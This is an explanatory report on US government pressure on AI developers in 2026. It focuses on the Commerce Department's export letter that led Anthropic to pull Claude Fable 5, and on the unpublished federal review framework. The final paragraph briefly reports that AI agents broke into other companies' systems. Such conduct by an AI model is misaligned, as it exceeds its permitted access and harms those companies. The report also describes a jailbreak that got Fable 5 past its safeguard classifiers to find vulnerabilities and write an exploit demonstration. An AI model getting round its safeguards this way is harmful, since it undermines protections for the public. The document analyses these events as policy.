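# Enforcing unwritten government expectations against AI developers: pressure, fair procedure and recourse

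## What an unwritten expectation is, and how it differs from a rule

An unwritten expectation is conduct that officials want from a company and may penalise it for omitting, although no published rule requires it. In the leading AI policy case, recounted in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), the US Commerce Department sent a private letter in June 2026 restricting foreign access to Claude Fable 5, the newest model from the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic took the model offline three days after releasing it. Whether a government may act this way depends on how it ordinarily imposes obligations on companies.

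### The ordinary chain: statute, rule, order, court

A federal agency can tell companies what to do only if a statute gives it that power. Congress often writes statutes in broad terms and leaves an agency with technical expertise to fill in the details by making rules. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets the default procedure for making them, and the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the steps. The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, giving its legal authority and the terms or subject of the proposed rule. Anyone interested may comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency reviews the comments, may change the text, and publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and its replies to the comments. The rule normally takes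 effect at least 30 days after that. If the rule is significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews both the proposal and the final text before publication. A valid rule made this way is as binding as a statute on everyone it covers.

The exceptions are broad, and several suit AI. An agency may skip notice and comment for guidance, for military or foreign affairs functions, and where the full process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, requires an agency that relies on this last ground, known as good cause, to state its finding and brief reasons in the rule. The same provision lets an agency skip publishing a proposal if it names the persons subject to the rule and serves them personally, or if they otherwise have actual notice. These exceptions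 excuse an agency from consulting the public first, but it still needs a statute that authorizes the rule.

An agency uses a rule to govern a class of people and an order to deal with one company, for example by granting or refusing a licence or directing the company to stop a practice. The order has to rest on a statute or on a rule made under one. The company can then challenge the order in court, because the APA creates a strong presumption that judges may review final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. The presumption does not hold where a statute precludes review or leaves the decision to the agency's discretion. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court may vacate a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, infringed a constitutional right or ignored a required procedure. A company can therefore ordinarily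 show a judge where an order departs from the rule, or where the rule departs from the statute.

Speed alone cannot explain why an expectation stays unwritten, because the good-cause exception allows an agency to go straight to a final rule in an emergency. Otherwise, a rule usually takes at least two months, plus the time to draft it and read the comments, and officials sometimes argue that this is too slow for a technology that changes by the month.

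### Guidance, requests and expectations

Much of what agencies tell companies is not law. *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018) defines guidance as all general statements, short of binding regulations, that advise the public how an agency plans to use its discretion or interpret the law. The word also commonly covers an agency's answer to a single company that asks how a rule applies to its own facts. Parrillo, a Yale law professor, told Congress that guidance matters for transparency because it makes an agency more predictable. Guidance cannot create a duty, so an agency that wants to penalise a company for ignoring it has to prove a breach of the underlying statute or rule.

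Agencies are meant to apply guidance flexibly, but critics have long complained that in practice agencies follow it rigidly and so press companies to do the same. If the critics are right, an agency can get much of the effect of a rule without the procedure for making one. Parrillo examined the complaint in a later empirical study, *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*.

When an official makes a request, the company may decline. Officials can lawfully explain their worries, argue, and offer help in return, but refusing breaks no law, so they have no grounds to punish it. An unwritten expectation can begin with the same phone call and the same polite wording, but if the company refuses, officials turn to some other power they hold over it, such as control over a licence or a contract.

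| Instrument | How officials make it | Whom it covers | What follows if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Notice, comment and publication under a statute, unless an exception applies | Everyone in a stated class | The penalties in the statute |
| Order | A decision in one case, under a statute or rule | The company named | Enforcement, usually with a right to go to court |
| Guidance | A published statement or a letter, without notice and comment | Anyone the agency deals with | Nothing, unless the company also broke a statute or rule |
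| Request | A letter, meeting or call | The company asked | Nothing |
| Unwritten expectation | Often the same letter, meeting or call | Whichever company officials have in mind | Possible use of a power that exists for some other reason |

### Four ways a rule can be missing

A company that says "there was no rule" may mean any of four things, and its legal position differs with each.

An expectation may not be written down anywhere. For example, an official might phone a developer and say the department would like a launch to wait until after a summit. No statute, regulation or memo mentions launches and summits, so the developer has no text to consult, and a judge would have little to examine except what officials did afterwards.

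Officials may have written a standard but kept it secret. An agency might set a maximum score on a hacking test, classify the number, and refuse a permit to a developer whose model exceeds it. Even if officials applied that limit consistently, the developer could not have known what score to stay below. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), comes close to this. It directs agencies to build a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Under the order, the designation leads only to a voluntary arrangement for government access before release, so the secrecy does a developer little harm unless officials attach further consequences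 to it.

A rule may also be public but vague. Suppose a regulation requires developers to keep their models "reasonably secure", and a regulator fines a developer after one inventive user defeats its safeguards. The developer knew it had a duty, but disputes that anyone could have known beforehand that the duty covered such a case.

A rule may also be public and clear, but officials may use it for a purpose its drafters never had in mind. Suppose a regulation requires a permit for equipment that could damage undersea cables, and an agency invokes it to hold up a chatbot because customers abroad would reach the service through a cable. The developer could have read the whole regulation without expecting it to apply to a chatbot. Its best argument is that Congress never gave the agency authority over chatbots.

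One dispute can combine several of these. Officials may make a request by telephone, be refused, and then invoke an old rule written for another purpose.

### The models and the agencies

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Developers train such models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to do what it would otherwise refuse. Schneider links the June letter to a concern about jailbreaks. Users find jailbreaks after the developer has done its own testing, so a company can follow every procedure it has published and still face one.

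Two parts of the Commerce Department matter most. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on civilian technology and can bind a company by requiring a licence for an export and then refusing it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cannot bind companies. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the Commerce Department's page *Super Intelligence* explains. The center's tasks on NIST's page of the same name include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and help with voluntary standards, but not approving or forbidding releases.

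The Center is also small and institutionally weak. It has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The story also reports, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that officials recently asked the Center's staff to report informally to a White House office. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the Center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

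The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency within the Department of War, handles the classified work. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models count as "covered". The White House oversees all these bodies. An executive order directs agencies but does not by itself create duties for private companies. Since the autumn, the White House has also had a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A developer may therefore hear from an office that can refuse it a licence, an office that can only test its model, or a member of the president's circle with no regulatory post, and it may not be obvious which speaks for the government.

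### Which rules bind a frontier developer in late 2026

No federal statute sets conditions for releasing a frontier model. The administration has said that it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and Vance repeated that position when the White House presented an industry accord in September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Both the accord and the framework for government review under Executive Order 14409 are voluntary. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that even the draft of that order disclaimed any mandatory authority.

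The disclaimer in section 3(c) of the signed text is narrow. It provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Section 5 preserves agencies' authority under other law and provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the government. A company therefore could not sue on section 3(c) alone, and BIS kept all its existing export powers.

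Binding rules written for frontier models come from the states. The earliest, and the best contrast with an unwritten expectation, is *California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A developer can tell from the text whether the act covers it. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and a large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. When the state's Department of Technology proposes updates to these definitions, the act requires it to consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that it falls within them.

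The act also lists the duties. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, through specified kinds of incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. Before or when it deploys a new model, the developer must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its risk assessments, but it does not need California's approval for the model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty, through a civil action, and the maximum is $1 million per violation.

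Publishing a rule does not remove all doubt about what it requires. The act leaves developers to write their own frameworks, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement the act, treats the proper level of detail as a question California still has to settle. The act also shows how guidance can lawfully become binding through a process written in the statute. The state may designate a federal guidance document as an alternative standard for reporting incidents. A developer can then choose to declare that it will follow that document, and it violates state law if it fails to.

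New York and Illinois have followed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois enacted its statute on 6 July 2026 and became the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The Illinois statute takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its audit and framework duties do not begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three statutes "essentially a national framework". That is a fair description of their rules on transparency and safety procedures, but the statutes do not settle when the federal government may stop a release.

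Federal AI policy in mid-2026 consisted largely of dealings with individual companies. *Trump's shadow AI policy*, published by Axios, described company-specific interventions outside formal rulemaking, with few published standards. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, more harshly called the approach "vibe policymaking". Both are journalism or commentary, and neither establishes whether officials acted unlawfully, since a policy can be erratic and still rest on a valid power. The narrower and harder legal question is what a government may do to a company that broke no stated rule.

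## What Anthropic was asked to do in June 2026, and what followed

Officials and Anthropic communicated largely by telephone in June 2026, and the evidence for what they said is uneven. The Commerce Department's letter and Anthropic's public statements establish the main events. Much of the rest comes from anonymous sources in press reports, most of whom were defending one side.

### Testing and friction before the launch

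Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. When the company released the first one in April, it gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that would use it to find and patch weaknesses in their own systems. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the programme started with 12 partners, and that Anthropic eventually gave the administration a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, which the administration approved. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off one global telecommunications company when the government asked.

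The Washington Post reported that this episode damaged trust, and that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the jailbreak was only part of the reason for the June letter. The Post relied on anonymous sources. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the newspaper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is executive chairman of Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak.

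Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model that Anthropic offered to the public, and the government had a chance to examine it before release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that somebody would probably find one eventually. A person close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*) that Anthropic notified the government several times of the planned release date and that the government did not object.

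Anthropic released the model a week after Executive Order 14409 was issued. The order's voluntary arrangement, which lets a developer give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, was not ready until August, so no developer could have followed it in early June.

### From the release to the letter

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Fable 5 passed risky questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*.

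Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first Glasswing partners. Its researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found prompts that got past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gives the fullest public description of what they found. The prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's 12 June statement had mentioned only the identification of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", so the later account is somewhat less favourable to the company.

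Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with White House officials during a call that had been scheduled for another subject, according to two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. The officials sent Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak that day and said the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models were also a concern. Politico's source suggested instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) leaves open who started the exchange. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security. At least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and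 Friday morning, according to Axios.

The White House then asked the NSA to help review the problem. The NSA replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to the unnamed people cited in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). The reply came within about a day of Jassy's call.

The two sides describe the calls of Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. The person on Anthropic's side described a call at 1 pm Eastern Time in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Several outlets reported the 90-minute figure, but those that identify a source cite someone close to Anthropic, possibly the same person each time.

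Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke that day with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, among others, according to Politico's reporting, summarised in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent reportedly replied that Amodei was making a bad decision. Lutnick and Amodei also spoke while the Commerce Department was drafting its letter. Anthropic could therefore put its case to the official about to sign the order, although by its own account it did not yet know the details of the charge.

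Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm, nearly three hours after the reported deadline. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report. Lutnick told Anthropic that until further notice it needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter explained how to apply for a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. It cited export-control laws but did not explain why these two models needed to be restricted. Lawyers disagree about how well those laws fit an online AI model. Both models were offline by about 10 pm.

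### Why a bar on foreigners reached every customer

Anthropic withdrew the models from American customers because the order was so broad and took effect so quickly, although the letter contained no instruction to do so.

Export-control rules can treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The letter relied on this idea, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as any organisation not incorporated in the United States. A customer's location or bank card does not reveal legal status, so Anthropic would have had to check it for each user, which the company said it could not reliably do in real time. The order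 also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The order took effect at once, and each foreign user who gained access could have exposed Anthropic to penalties. With a few weeks' notice, the company might have built a check to screen out foreign users or reopened the models to a small group of verified American organisations. In its share prospectus, where a false statement can bring legal liability, Anthropic wrote that the restrictions prompted it to disable the models for all customers to ensure compliance, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

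The practical result was what officials had reportedly asked for by telephone at 1 pm. A power over exports had also removed a product from the domestic market. No public evidence shows whether officials chose the wording for that effect. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### The two accounts, point by point

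The main account from a named source on the administration's side is a 13 June post on X by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, that he declined, and that the administration then issued the order "reluctantly". Sacks also denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* includes harsher criticism from unnamed officials and replies from a person close to Anthropic.

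| Point | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | They told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the executive order | It gave notice of the release several times and heard no objection | Unnamed sources on both sides; both statements could be true |
| What Amazon found | A way into the full cyber abilities of Mythos | A narrow bypass, exposing abilities that weaker public models share | Disputed; Anthropic has published its comparison with other models |
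| What officials showed the company | Enough proof to justify concern | Verbal evidence only, and no details in the first call | Disputed as to the calls; the letter itself gave no reasons |
| What officials asked for | Fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Take the models down within 90 minutes | Sacks is on record; the deadline rests on unnamed sources |
| How the company answered | Amodei refused | It never refused a fix | Disputed; the models did stay online past the reported deadline |
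| The company's attitude | Reckless and dismissive; it said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes | Disputed, and unnamed sources on both sides |

The dispute over whether Anthropic refused may be narrower than it looks. Anthropic did not take the models down when officials first asked, but it denies having refused to fix anything. Amodei was arguing at the time that the bypass was minor, and an official who thought it serious could easily have taken that as a refusal. On 30 June, Anthropic announced its eventual fix, a retrained classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It could hardly have trained and tested such a system in an afternoon, so if the 90-minute deadline was real, Anthropic had little choice but to withdraw the models. Officials might have accepted less than a finished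 repair, however. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened had Anthropic "moved to fix or pause access".

Anthropic has the more detailed public evidence on how serious the jailbreak was. Its staff gave the same tasks to other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check. Katie Moussouris, the head of the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that network defenders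 ask.

The NSA's reported conclusion addressed a separate question, whether someone could remove the guardrails. Anthropic had said that a serious bypass was likely in time. An official could accept that Amazon's example was harmless and still reasonably fear the next one, since only those guardrails kept the public from the abilities of Mythos. But that worry already existed on 9 June, when Anthropic released the model after weeks of testing in which the government took part.

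Officials may have had another reason that they did not share. Semafor reported, again from unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. According to Nolan, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. If the suspicion influenced the decision, Anthropic had no opportunity to answer it.

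### What exactly did officials expect?

Four expectations appear in the officials' statements, and they differ in who expressed them, when, and how.

Telling the government early is the only one of these expectations with a published basis, the voluntary invitation in the executive order. Anthropic appears to have done most of what the order invites. It let government testers try the safeguards and, according to its side, announced the date. Fox Business, citing multiple sources, reports that officials called the launch a "test case", which suggests that they wanted something more. A person close to Anthropic disputes other points in the article but is not reported as disputing this one. However, a company that is warned officials will be watching still does not know what it must do to satisfy them.

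Did officials expect Anthropic to wait for their consent? After the letter went out, an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. That is close to a licensing rule, but the official stated it anonymously, ten days after an executive order that avoided licensing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of the letter, also reports an official saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security apparatus, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could do nothing to meet that condition, because the work was the government's. The closest precedent for seeking consent is the Glasswing list, which the administration approved in the spring. That list concerned which organisations could use a restricted model, so a company could reasonably have thought that a public model with safeguards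 was a separate matter.

In the *Scoop* report, the official said that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to "pause releasing" the models, which might suggest a request before 9 June. The later and fuller Axios story dates the efforts to have the model pulled to Friday 12 June, and Anthropic's side says that nobody objected before the launch. The 12 June date fits the rest of the record better.

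The best-supported candidate for the unwritten expectation is that Anthropic would withdraw the model on request. Sacks stated this publicly and by name, and people on Anthropic's side agree that officials asked the company to withdraw the model, though they describe different terms. Officials told Anthropic by telephone before the government acted, but only on the day of the letter, and Sacks published the expectation the day after. Anthropic therefore knew what officials wanted only a few hours before the order arrived, and had nothing in writing that said it had to agree.

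The last candidate is that Anthropic was expected to show enough seriousness. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness", and officials told Fox Business that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a public log of AI news, quoted an Axios report of 15 June in which a source suggested that the solution might be an "attitude fix" after which everyone felt "safe, secure and happy". All these remarks came after the letter, from anonymous sources. They may well be honest accounts of what annoyed officials, and a regulator can reasonably consider a company's candour when deciding how far to trust it. But seriousness cannot be measured as a standard of conduct, and a company that disputes the evidence in good faith cannot tell in advance whether officials will see its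 objections as engagement or dismissal.

### Kessler's testimony on who decided

In June, the Commerce Department declined to comment on the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, explained the letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing on 14 July, but only because members asked about it. S&P Global (2026) reported the exchanges. Kessler's prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), covers penalties, tariffs and connected cars and does not mention Anthropic.

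Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy's reported intervention. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler said that the function belonged to another part of the Commerce Department and cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

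This is hard to match with the rest of the record. The press accounts describe a review by the NSA, which belongs to another department, but do not mention one by the Center between Jassy's call and the letter. The Center's researchers did test Fable 5's original and improved safeguards at some stage. According to Anthropic's summary of their view, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", though strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap. Even so, Kessler named as the assessor the body whose reported opinion gives the order the least support. The date and findings of the assessment might have resolved the difficulty, but Kessler's reported answers include neither.

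Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was required. When a company applies for an export licence, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review the application alongside BIS. The June letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. Kessler said that for these letters "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process". So BIS can impose a licence requirement with fewer formal checks than it applies when deciding whether to grant the licence. The Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director were on the calls in June, and the NSA reportedly gave its opinion, but the procedure did not require any department outside Commerce to agree or record a reason.

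Members of both parties questioned this approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policies through private letters to individual companies, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler described the restrictions as a step toward objective standards for reviewing frontier models. Asked whether the administration would establish public, industry-wide rules, Kessler answered, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Kessler cited the executive order as the framework for now.

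Representative Ami Bera then asked what authority the government had to make the next developer come forward under a voluntary order. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. Unlike the remarks to Axios and Fox Business, this came from a named official speaking in public about every frontier developer. Kessler also attached a consequence to declining an invitation that the president had called voluntary.

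## When a voluntary request works as a requirement

Under Executive Order 14409, the government invites developers to cooperate and sets no penalty for declining. Developers' freedom to decline in practice depends on how officials have combined that invitation since June with the export control powers of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model", the classified designation based on cyber abilities. It could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. It could also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", which would get the model early and are meant to strengthen national defences. Elsewhere in the order, the president tells the Department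 of Homeland Security to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to its trusted partners. The public usually gets it later, so the wait before a general launch can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected that draft because he feared it would stifle innovation, and David Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

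Fenwick says section 3(c), which disclaims mandatory licensing, explicitly bars turning the arrangement into a licence. This overstates the clause, which does not limit BIS's export powers.

The order also leaves open what happens if government testers need more than 30 days, or if they disagree with the developer about how serious a flaw is. It sets no limit on how long access to the model can stay restricted to trusted partners. Since the arrangement is voluntary, the developer presumably decides in each case. The Brennan Center agrees that developers could apparently release a model over the government's objections, but adds that they know they might face legal and financial backlash.

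### How OpenAI came to hold back GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next developer to release a model of this class. On 26 June, when it was ready to launch GPT-5.6, the framework did not exist and the order against Anthropic was two weeks old. By 27 June the administration had begun to relax that order by choosing which companies could use Anthropic's models (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*).

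OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. Its announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, continued: "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview". The preview went to a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" in a public post and said it replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 came out the next day, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The request therefore delayed the general launch by 13 days.

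This is better than most of the surviving evidence from the Anthropic dispute because the company confirmed both the request and the change of plan. Neither message mentions a threat.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the choice of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean it sent a list. Ruwitch and Simon report that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen users. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao 高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, goes further and describes officials approving access case by case. If officials could remove names from the list, they were doing more than receiving information, although the executive order invites developers to choose partners together with the government.

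The order, however, contains nothing about officials deciding when the partner stage should end. Axios's phrase "green light" suggests that they made that decision for GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this formalised government approval of public releases. "Formalised" is too strong, since "green light" was Axios's phrase and the administration published no decision or criteria. But if OpenAI was waiting for officials' approval, it was in much the same position as a company waiting for a permit.

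### A finished framework that few people have read

The agencies' deadline for the framework was 1 August. CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details. The next day the Office of the National Cyber Director went through it with more than ten companies at the White House. Gao lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among them, and Forlini adds several smaller companies. Forlini's sources spoke of a "current draft" and said that attendees discussed holding another event, so the text may not have been quite finished.

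Outsiders know the framework's content only through unnamed people. The fullest account is Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The second term could also be broader than the executive order, which bases the designation on cyber abilities alone.

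Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials asked them to send versions as close to launch-ready as possible. Various administration officials carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge. Gao similarly reports that the White House had put nobody in sole charge of AI oversight, and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick shared the lead. A developer may therefore have to ask several people whether a review is over.

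Under one reported term, the model would stay in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed access logs and limited use by the developer's own employees. AI companies use unreleased models in their own work, so a developer that volunteers could lose some use of its best system for a month. Nolan notes that the restriction has a safety reason, since critics have long called the internal use of unreleased models a blind spot in oversight.

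Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. Two people who attended told Gao that administration advisers said the government would not put such models through voluntary testing for now. This gives their developers more freedom, and some people told Nolan that it could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Others who work with open weights feared that customers would prefer closed models they saw as "government-approved". Some did not know whether they were allowed to submit a model. Smaller laboratories also worried that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules in private. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

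The exclusion is odd on security grounds. A developer can switch off a closed model that proves dangerous, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Nolan observes that the open-weight releases that most worry Washington come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American review was unlikely to cover those, but it could have covered open-weight models made in the United States.

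The White House has not explained the secrecy, and it declined to comment to Axios. Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* notes that the executive order does not require publication. Forlini found it unclear whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid comment from outside researchers, or something else. The order requires the test itself to be secret, and there is a sensible case for that. If the government published the threshold, a developer could train a model to score just below it, and an attacker could learn which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous. The case for keeping the procedure secret seems weaker, because publishing how long a review lasts, who runs it and how an organisation becomes a trusted partner would reveal no hacking technique.

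People who disagree about much else have criticised the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), a group of senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that it gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

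Kessler told Congress on 14 July that he expected public, industry-wide rules, as Swift reported, but the framework finished less than three weeks later was neither public nor binding. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It had still not been released by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. There was no sign of a release in early December, and a lawsuit is seeking the text.

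### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and a group of technology companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord, which he posted on his social media platform. He called the document "almost like a constitution, in a way". The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" on whether their systems behave as designed, and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord was a response to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that summer that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

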